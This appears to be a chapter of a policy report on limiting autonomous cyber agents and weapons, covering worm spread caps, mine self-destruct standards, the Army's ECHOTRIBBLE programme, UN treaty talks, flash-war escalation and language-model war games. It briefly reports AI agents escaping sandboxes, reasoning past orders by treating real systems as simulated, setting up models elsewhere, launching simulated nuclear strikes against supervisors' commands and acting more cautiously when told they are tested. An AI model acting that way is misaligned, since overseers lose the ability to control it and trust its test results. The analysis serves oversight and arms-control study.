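The cap of three attempts keeps the worm's spread small only if its makers have correctly estimated the chance that an attempt succeeds on networks they do not own. An expiry date ends the spread whatever that chance is, provided the clocks on infected machines are right, but it does not determine how many copies exist by then. If a generation takes an hour instead of a day, a date 20 days away allows 480 generations instead of 20.

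An average can also mislead. At 0.4, a worm that starts from one copy has about a 56 per cent chance of dying out even without an expiry date, so a trial release might well look harmless. If the makers plant ten copies, the number of initial infections in Stuxnet's logs, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 0.3 per cent.

A generation counter limits a worm's spread without relying on the clock or the chance that each attempt succeeds. Suppose the original carries the number 5, each copy carries one less than its parent, and a copy numbered 0 cannot reproduce. With three attempts each, there can never be more than 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 copies, including the original. But the worm cannot reach a target six steps away, and Stuxnet's makers, who had no direct route into Natanz, might have found that limit unacceptable. The counter works only if no copy can change it.

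### Recall and self-destruction

Operators can recall a system only if their order reaches it. In 2012, soon after researchers exposed the spying program Flame, its operators sent infected computers a module that deleted Flame's files and overwrote the disk space they had occupied. Symantec saw this on computers it had deliberately infected to study Flame. The recall could not reach machines that had lost contact with Flame's control servers, or copies that antivirus companies had already collected. The operators were probably trying to hide evidence rather than protect bystanders.

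A weapon can destroy itself without receiving a signal, and land mines provide the best figures on how well this works. In 1996 states amended the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol's technical annex sets standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and for those that soldiers lay outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine.

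If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could still be intact after a month, but no more than ten should be live after four months. A mechanism that failed 10 per cent of the time would therefore need a back-up that failed no more than 1 per cent of the time. The standard is achievable because the back-up relies on the battery running down, which happens whether or not the mechanism has failed.

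These are design standards, and mines can perform worse in use. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reviewed the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon had described the mechanism as almost perfectly reliable, yet a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait found well over a thousand that had not exploded. Some may never have armed, and their batteries would have been dead by then, but clearance teams still had to deal with them all. Many governments thought the standard was not enough, and in 1997 they agreed a separate treaty banning all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

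Software can run for as long as its host does because it has no battery of its own to run out. Its makers could add a similar limit by making it depend on something people must keep supplying, such as a permission that expires unless renewed. But renewing it requires contact with the software, which a secret operation tries to avoid.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

On 19 October 2026, Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme to develop AI agents mainly for offensive missions. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* calls the documents leaked, but Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports that the Army had circulated them to potential contractors.

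In a scenario shown to vendors in June, somebody loads the agent onto a laptop. It finds other possible targets on the same network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. The agents should be able to work on networks cut off from the internet. They should report to the Army as little as possible and hide any transmissions they have to make. Operators can set initial triggers for what and where to attack. Once an agent has disabled or deleted its target, it should destroy itself, ideally before the victim notices. According to the project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight".

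It is not known whether a working tool exists. The Army considered 65 proposals and heard from five companies in early October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that it chose one on 8 October for a future contract. The command's current agents still work with a person in the loop, and in August its commander, Lieutenant General Eubank, said that "humans are all responsible for risk", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The documents describe a tool that would act with much less supervision than these agents.

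ECHOTRIBBLE's design includes two scope limiters, triggers and self-destruction. The press accounts mention no expiry date or cap on copies, though the Army may have required both elsewhere. These limits would matter because an agent designed to delete itself when its work is done may keep running if it goes astray and cannot find its target.

Triggers also limit which target an agent attacks, but not how it reaches that target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asked whether an agent would go through an American water utility, and "take that down too", because the adversary had hidden its control server there. The Army did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage.

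Stealth makes recall much harder. An agent that contacts its operators every hour can receive a recall within the hour, but it makes about 720 connections a month, any of which a defender might notice. Weekly contact gives defenders only four or five chances a month, but a copy of the agent can keep working for up to seven days after the recall. On an isolated network, both schedules may fail. A permission that lapses unless renewed would at least stop a copy that had lost contact, but an enemy could then stop the agents by cutting the link, so the Army would be tempted to issue permissions that last a long time.

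Stealth also makes self-destruction hard to confirm. If the agents made 1,000 copies and 1 per cent failed to delete themselves, ten would remain. The Army might not know how many copies the agents had made, let alone where the ten were.

Dubber and Lazar, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such agents can copy, distribute and embed themselves so redundantly that they resist containment "in ways no physical system can". *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that rogue agents able to sustain themselves could be extremely hard to detect and counter, but calls this more speculative than the risk of people misusing them. Redundancy is a serious problem for recall, because missing one copy may undo the work. It matters less for a limit built into every copy. Gauss's payload, for example, is useless without the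 key no matter how many copies exist.

### Instructions and external controls

Suppose an operator orders an agent to disable only the computers of one missile brigade. If the order is an instruction to a language model, the agent has to interpret it, deciding whether a fuel depot's server belongs to the brigade and whether passing through a water company's network counts as attacking the company. An agent that interprets its order could still recognize the target if the brigade renamed its folders, whereas a payload locked like Gauss's would no longer unlock. But it could also reason its way past the order, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests when it convinced itself that real systems were simulated.

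William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that public AI technology lacks the sense a young corporal has of what he probably shouldn't do. An agent without that sense needs more of its limits written down and is more likely to misread them.

Code outside the agent can enforce a limit without interpreting it. For example, a gateway between the agent and the network might block every connection to an address that isn't on a permitted list, whatever the agent's reasons for trying it. Testers can check the list directly. But external code can have gaps. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandboxes through a shared store of software packages.

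Defenders can use such a gateway more easily than attackers can. The defence ministry controls the machines around its network defender, so it can put the gateway where the agent cannot change it. An attacking agent runs on the enemy's computer, so the gateway would have to travel with it, and a capable agent might alter the gateway. The experimental worm that rewrote its own list of blocked addresses shows this is possible.

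The Army could instead keep the AI model on its own server and send only commands into the enemy's network. Every action would then pass through a gateway the Army controlled, and switching off the server would halt every copy of the agent that depended on it. But the agent could not work without contact with the server, and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents call for as little contact as possible. The Army would also have to stop the agent from setting up a model elsewhere, which agents have done in Anthropic's experiments, according to Tom's Hardware.

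A lock like Gauss's works without contact with the agent or control of its surroundings. The agent could carry its destructive tools encrypted, with a key that only the target's computer can supply. This would restrict an agent that depends on those tools, but it would do little to restrict one that can write new tools or wipe a disk with commands already on the computer. Such locks therefore become less effective as agents become more capable.

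An armed force can therefore place strong external limits on an attacking agent if it gives up some secrecy. It can also place strong limits on the payload, but only if it knows the target in detail and the agent cannot replace its tools. ECHOTRIBBLE's reported requirements make both kinds of limit difficult.

### Limits set by treaty

A state may hesitate to limit its own weapons if its rivals do not limit theirs, so some governments want common rules. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) included many of the limits that engineers already use. It would have had states restrict a weapon's targets, operating time, area and number of engagements. It would also have had them ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A weapon that nobody could recall might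 therefore comply by destroying itself, as some mines do. But the draft did not set a maximum failure rate for these mechanisms.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the agreed elements include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and a requirement for control and human judgment, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States and Russia had pushed through late changes. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to ethics and to design and development, and covers only the law of war instead of all international law. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two delegations also deleted a requirement that a person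 check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

The late changes affected the section on human judgment and control, so the December limits may not all have survived. The limit on a system changing its own mission parameters was apparently still there on the last day, because Turkey put on record how it understood that paragraph. The loss of the words "predictable" and "reliable" matters a great deal for scope limiters, because they are only useful if they work reliably. A state could now fit a self-destruct mechanism and claim to meet the agreed standard without showing how often the mechanism fails.

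In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for stricter limits than the September text contains. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and asked states to restore a clause from earlier drafts that limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Austria accepted the September text but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should decide how it keeps weapons under human control. Turkey opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

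The argument continued at the convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block a decision.

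Shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed on a weaker mandate. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts will "develop" an instrument over two years, according to Yeni Şafak. They will also recommend whether it should be binding. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

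The same report shows why supporters are hard to count. It lists European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. In October, according to Anews, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. That is more states than are party to the convention, but a General Assembly vote does not override the convention's consensus requirement.

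Even a binding protocol might not cover software like ECHOTRIBBLE. The convention deals with conventional weapons, and it is unclear whether a program that deletes files would fit the December draft's description of an autonomous weapon.

The experts could set a maximum failure rate, as the mines protocol does. Testers could measure that rate by releasing copies of an agent on a large closed network with broken links, wrong clocks and decoy targets, then counting the copies that left their area, kept running past their expiry date or ignored a recall. If none of 3,000 copies ran past its date, and the copies failed independently, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the limit for mines still live after 120 days. They should then repeat the trial with attackers who have studied the agent. Some copies would receive their limits as instructions,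 while external code would enforce the same limits on others. If the external limits held and the instructions did not, the result would support the claim that built-in limits can replace supervision, but only for missions where an armed force can enforce them this way. If capable agents got past both kinds of limit, the pessimists would be right that such limits cannot make up for a wrongly learned goal.

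## Can automated forces escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it?

Scope limiters restrict what one side's systems can do, but they don't control how two sides' systems react to each other. In a flash war, every system might respond to an attack exactly as its owners allowed, and the fighting could still escalate before anyone could stop it. No flash war has been recorded, so people who fear one argue from a stock-market crash, the arithmetic of retaliation and war games.

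### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, traces the fall to one large order. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion in total. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

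That instruction created a feedback loop. High-frequency trading programs, which can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them among themselves. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program counted these resales as volume, so if other programs traded 100,000 contracts among themselves in a minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next, even if almost no new buyers had arrived.

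The other programs do not seem to have gone wrong. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, although slower market makers did not. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. The selling program also followed its owner's instructions. It stayed inside its mandate, in the sense used here for weapons, but that mandate set no limit on price.

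By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, though traders could still place, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, although the selling program kept running until 2:51.

The pause did not stop the disruption in individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08.

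### Why nobody can halt a battle in the same way

An automatic rule that worked as fast as the trading programs halted E-mini trading and stopped the fall in prices. The rule was effective because a single exchange handled every E-mini trade. The halt applied to all traders at the same moment, so nobody lost an advantage by obeying it.

Scharre noted in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard. A commander can pause only his own forces. If the enemy's drones keep attacking, the pause has just put his side at a disadvantage, and if they stop too, he may not know whether they are obeying an order or reloading. Nor can anyone undo a mistaken strike the way a stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

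Two states could agree in advance on an automatic halt, for example by programming their drones to withdraw for ten minutes once losses passed a certain number. Each would have to trust the other's software without being able to inspect it, and the losing side might trigger the halt on purpose to regroup. The arrangement would still be useful if both governments feared a larger war more than they wanted to win the skirmish.

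### The arithmetic of retaliation

If two sides take turns to strike, and each reply is *r* times as strong as the strike before it, the *n*th reply is *r*^*n* times as strong as the first strike. After 60 replies, strikes are about 300 times as strong as the first if each reply is 10 per cent stronger (1.1^60), but only about 0.2 per cent as strong if each is 10 per cent weaker.

The two sides may respond differently. If one answers each blow with *a* times the force and the other with *b* times, the fighting grows when *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and fades when it is less. For example, if one side answers 30 per cent harder and the other 30 per cent softer, the product is 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so the fighting fades. If the restrained side answers only 20 per cent softer, the product is 1.04 and the fighting slowly grows.

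A conflict can escalate even if neither side wants it to and every system follows its orders to show restraint. Suppose both sides program their systems to reply 5 per cent more weakly than the blow they received, but their sensors overestimate every blow by 10 per cent. Each reply is then 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 times as strong as the blow before it, and the force grows about 14-fold in 60 replies.

Speed matters because it determines how many exchanges happen before people can intervene. If an exchange takes five seconds and officers need five minutes to understand the situation and act, they step in after 60 exchanges. If retaliation grows 10 per cent stronger with each exchange, it will be about 300 times as strong by then. If the officers need only two minutes, they step in after 24 exchanges, when it is about ten times as strong. Slowing each exchange to 12.5 seconds would have the same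 effect, even if officers still needed five minutes.

The model leaves out some important restraints, such as limited supplies of weapons. If each side had 1,000 drones that could strike only once, and the first strike used ten, one side would run out during its sixteenth reply, when the strikes had grown about 17-fold. A force could also make its systems stop after every tenth exchange until an officer approved more. In the model, one side's pause ends the fighting because the other side has no strike to answer, but a real enemy might use the pause to attack.

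The model also leaves out what governments want. A government defending a minor border post may accept a loss that a government fighting for its survival would not. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people can follow an order to defend themselves without starting a war, and that he was not sure AI systems would understand the consequences the same way. A study for the US Air Force by RAND, a research organisation, found that slightly better capabilities rarely, if ever, cause deterrence to fail. RAND saw the greatest danger in several technologies together aggravating older causes of war. A faster reply is therefore unlikely to start a war between governments that have little reason to fight.

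### War games with human players

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which drew on a war game with autonomous forces. The players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and some used the settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

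This game is the most direct experimental support for the flash-war argument, because people were present and still did not prevent the escalation. But RAND called the study exploratory, and one game cannot show how often this would happen. The players also knowingly gave autonomous systems some control to frighten the other side, which supports the view that people decide how far an operation goes.

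CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which the balance of AI capability between rivals seemed unlikely to affect experienced players' views of how risky escalation was. This result is compatible with RAND's. The CSIS games measured perceived risk, and a flash war would be dangerous partly because the people in charge had not expected it.

### Language models as national leaders

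Researchers have since run many crisis games with language models as the players. The best known is the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and the researchers ran every simulation ten times. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), arms races developed quickly even from a neutral start.

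Those models are now several generations old, and the result depended heavily on how researchers set up the game. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with a small model that had little safety training, and its average escalation score was 6.37 per country. Making its output less random cut this to 3.33, and a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut it to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks.

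*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

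| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games) |

GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the difference. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly.

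Payne also built accidents into the game, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive action and only that player knew it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The accidents resemble overreach because the rival saw an attack and could not tell that nobody had ordered it.

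### Why the simulations disagree

Other simulations have found much more restraint. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical scenarios chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios, varying the wording and the country they were advising. Half of the scenarios concerned crises and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent.

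GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and this benchmark, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of the gap comes from counting whole games instead of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of games, still well below 64 per cent. The rest may come from facing an opponent who retaliates, or from the goals and options Payne gave the players.

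In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of the goals they are given. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they do not claim to have found the cause. If they are right, the purpose a commander writes into a mandate could matter more than the choice of model.

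Models may also act differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. A reassuring result in an obvious safety test may therefore overstate how cautious a model would be in use.

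These simulations are weak evidence about weapons and cyber agents already in service. A model playing a president chooses a national policy, whereas a missile-defence computer decides whether a radar track is a threat. The simulated leaders also take turns, usually with no person able to step in, so the simulations cannot show whether machines act too fast for people to stop them. They are better evidence about the advice a model might give a real leader. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

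The advice can also be unreliable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not others. A model this inconsistent could mislead a leader even if its average answer were moderate.

### The pressure for speed in American doctrine

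The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine predicts that AI will speed up operations and shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time from detecting a target to firing at it. It cites adversaries' progress in AI and the speed of future warfare as reasons the forces may need fully autonomous systems.

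That reasoning could apply to every side. If both sides automate to keep up, neither gains a lasting advantage, but more exchanges happen in the minutes officers need to understand the situation.

The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for the effects and timing of operations in their area. It says that relying exclusively on AI would require clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

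The Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe current practice, but the doctrine's chapter on the future describes something else. Because the assurance covers only "critical" decisions, the Pentagon can also decide which ones need a person.

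A rule that a person must approve every strike would prevent a flash war only if that person had time to refuse. The strikes on Iran averaged at least one target every 86 seconds on the first day, although many people shared the work of checking the targets.

### Weapons that arrive more slowly than decisions

The main objection to the flash-war argument is that fast decisions matter only when weapons are also fast. An exchange lasts for the time needed to decide on a strike plus the time the strike takes to arrive. The table uses rough travel times to compare people who need five minutes to decide with machines that need one second.

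| Kind of fight | Time for a blow to arrive | Exchanges per hour if people decide | Exchanges per hour if machines decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles between continents | 30 minutes | 1.7 | 2 |
| Drones launched 2 km away at 100 km/h | 72 seconds | 10 | 49 |
| Cyberattacks through access already gained | 1 second | 12 | 1,800 |

Automation hardly changes the pace of a nuclear exchange. A government that detects a small attack has good reason to wait for more information. It would probably see other signs, such as mobilisation, before an attack large enough to destroy its forces. Replying to such an attack a few seconds sooner would gain it little. Waiting also gives people a chance to recognise a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought such a small attack made no sense, and ground radars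 had detected nothing, so he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

Scharre explains that leaders would have only minutes of that half hour to decide, because both the United States and Russia have an incentive to launch their missiles before an incoming strike destroys them. He thinks AI could help by giving leaders earlier and more reliable warnings. Automating the sensors could therefore make nuclear war less likely, even if automating the launch decision would be reckless.

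Cyber conflict and short-range fighting are much more exposed to rapid escalation, but their speed also has limits. The figure of 1,800 exchanges an hour assumes both sides have already broken into everything they want to attack. The operations against Ukraine that Maschmeyer studied took months to prepare, and even the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face needed hours to gain administrator-level access. A cyber flash war might therefore begin with a burst of attacks through existing access and then slow down.

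Short-range defences such as the Navy's automatic guns react in seconds, but a gun that only shoots down missiles gives the other side no new attack to retaliate against. The risk of escalation is greater if the defence also fires back at the launcher, or if it hits an aircraft with people aboard, as a Patriot missile system did in 2003.

People who still fear a flash war reply that slow weapons do not protect nuclear forces from fast fighting elsewhere. Automated cyberattacks could spread into the networks a state uses to detect a nuclear attack or command its own missiles, and the state might think its rival was blinding it before a first strike. *Algorithmic Stability* raises a related worry about the "dead hand", a fast, automated system that the Soviet Union developed to launch nuclear weapons. Blinding a state that has such a system could set off the launch its rival wanted to prevent.

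This reply is plausible, but the attack would have to reach a well-protected network, the state would have to misread the damage, and its leaders would have to act before anyone corrected the mistake. None of the simulations above tested that sequence. The flash-war argument is therefore strongest for networks and drones operating close together, and much weaker for nuclear weapons unless fighting spreads to them in this way.

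### Exercises that would test the argument

An exercise could put two teams of officers in charge of automated forces on simulated networks and a simulated border. Each team could pause only its own side. The organisers would vary the length of an exchange from seconds to minutes and calculate *a* × *b* from the measured strength of each side's replies. They would also record when the officers noticed the escalation and whether one side's pause was enough to end the fighting.

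If the fighting escalated out of control only when exchanges were fast, that would be strong evidence for the flash-war argument. If it escalated just as much when officers had plenty of time, the cause would more likely be their orders or their own choices. The organisers would need many runs, because even 30 without a runaway escalation would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent.

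Some runs should test whether the fighting spreads. The organisers could connect the simulated networks to a mock nuclear warning system operated by a separate crew, then see whether the automated attacks reach the system and whether the crew mistakes the damage for preparations for a first strike.

League and Dawson propose a cheaper test of the language models. Researchers would run one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the players received a goal or set their own, and whether they picked moves from a list or wrote them freely. If escalation depended mainly on the goal, commanders could reduce the danger by changing their orders. If the model escalated regardless of its goal, they would have good reason to keep it away from decisions about force.

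## Does military secrecy prevent detection and learning?

The results of such exercises, including any failures they revealed, would probably be classified. Pessimists fear that a fielded system will repeat a failure because the people who could fix it never hear about it. Those who trust command and testing reply that an armed force can investigate a failure thoroughly without telling the public. Secrecy could stop anyone from noticing that a system had exceeded its mandate, or keep one unit's discovery from others that use the same system.

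### How secrecy keeps a failure from the people who could fix it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies divide secret work into compartments, and people cleared for one often cannot read the files of another. Specialists in any large organisation struggle to follow each other's work, which sociologists call "structural secrecy". A National Academies volume on intelligence analysis explains that formal secrecy adds to this problem. The strike on the school at Minab may have involved structural secrecy, since an analyst noted the changes at the site in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

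Suppose ten units in separate compartments use the same agent, and each has an average of one failure of a certain kind every two years. Suppose also that people need to see three similar failures before they blame the agent rather than bad luck or the enemy. If the failures are independent, the ten units together have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least three in a year. The chance that at least one unit sees three or more on its own is only about 13 per cent.

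Secrecy may also keep AI suppliers from learning about their models' failures. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a task force of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) that will assess how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified networks. It is not publicly known how much the companies will see there. Anthropic found the breaches in its own tests by searching its records, but the maker of a model on an isolated network would get no records unless the government shared them. If it did not, the military would have evidence of a failure without the company's training data, which is needed to explain it.

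Damage from an agent could spread between organisations more easily than warnings about it. About 600 organisations connect to the main American top-secret network, according to ExecutiveGov, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer warned that the effects of one AI system's actions could spread to all of them.

The best reason for military secrecy is to avoid revealing a weakness to the enemy. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, people have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software in Russian drones, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. A force that published what confuses its drones would help the enemy take such measures sooner. But secrecy can also keep an ally that uses the same software from learning about the weakness.

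A government that denies an operation cannot openly investigate what went wrong with it. The public learned of Stuxnet because a private antivirus firm found it. Militaries also run secret weapons tests in acknowledged wars. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that in about mid-2024 Ukrainian forces tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The claim surfaced two years later and was still unconfirmed in August 2026.

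People may also avoid learning from errors to protect their careers. Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in *Learning From Past Disasters, Preventing Future Ones* (Common Dreams, 2008) that organisations have an "anti-learning mechanism": they avoid studying their errors because a study might leak and bring blame. Strict secrecy could in principle help, since people may be franker when they do not expect a leak, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to force an inquiry that a commander would rather avoid. For example, the public learned only from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship on false information.

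### Kargu-2 in Libya

Outsiders have had to reconstruct the two best-known cases of possible autonomous attack. The older case involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by recognising objects through its camera.

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, began driving back the army of Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage, which states that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but not that they did so or killed anyone. Artillery and rockets also supported the offensive,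 so it is hard to attribute any death to a particular drone.

Others deny that the drone chose its own targets, but they disagree about whether people controlled its navigation. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites unnamed sources who said the drones flew to the target area autonomously and operators then decided whether to strike. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said people controlled the navigation as well. He added that Turkey had the technology to field an autonomous version.

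Witnesses could not have determined whether the drones in Libya were operating autonomously. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that an autonomous drone looks just like a piloted one. Even taking one apart may not show what it can do. The article also says that the drones' presence violated an arms embargo. Publishing the flight records might therefore have supplied evidence of the violation.

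The operators may know far more than the public. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes how valuable it would be for a military to find out whether such weapons worked as intended without supervision. The case shows that secrecy can keep outside investigators from establishing what happened, but it doesn't show that the drone's makers or users failed to learn from it.

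### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators learned much more about the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case public. The drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian officials said that its small onboard Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code showing which kinds of object its makers had trained it to attack.

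Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that operators sent the drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Ukrainian investigators have reconstructed the attack from several pieces of evidence, but parts of their account are still inference.

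| Claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was steering the drone | It had no antenna, and the group sent no signals | Little, if the officials' description is accurate |
| Its software chose the final target | The code listed kinds of object to attack | A record of that choice; a drone on a fixed route would also need no antenna |
| It was aiming at propane tanks | Its training covered them, and it was heading for a petrol station | It hit a wall instead, so the tanks are only the most likely target |
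| The evidence comes from the drone that killed the three | Ukrainian officials say investigators examined its wreckage | The newspaper did not show that wreckage, and the two drones its reporters saw came from earlier attacks |

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that, if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Many outlets have repeated the findings, but their reports rely on the same investigation and so do not independently confirm it.

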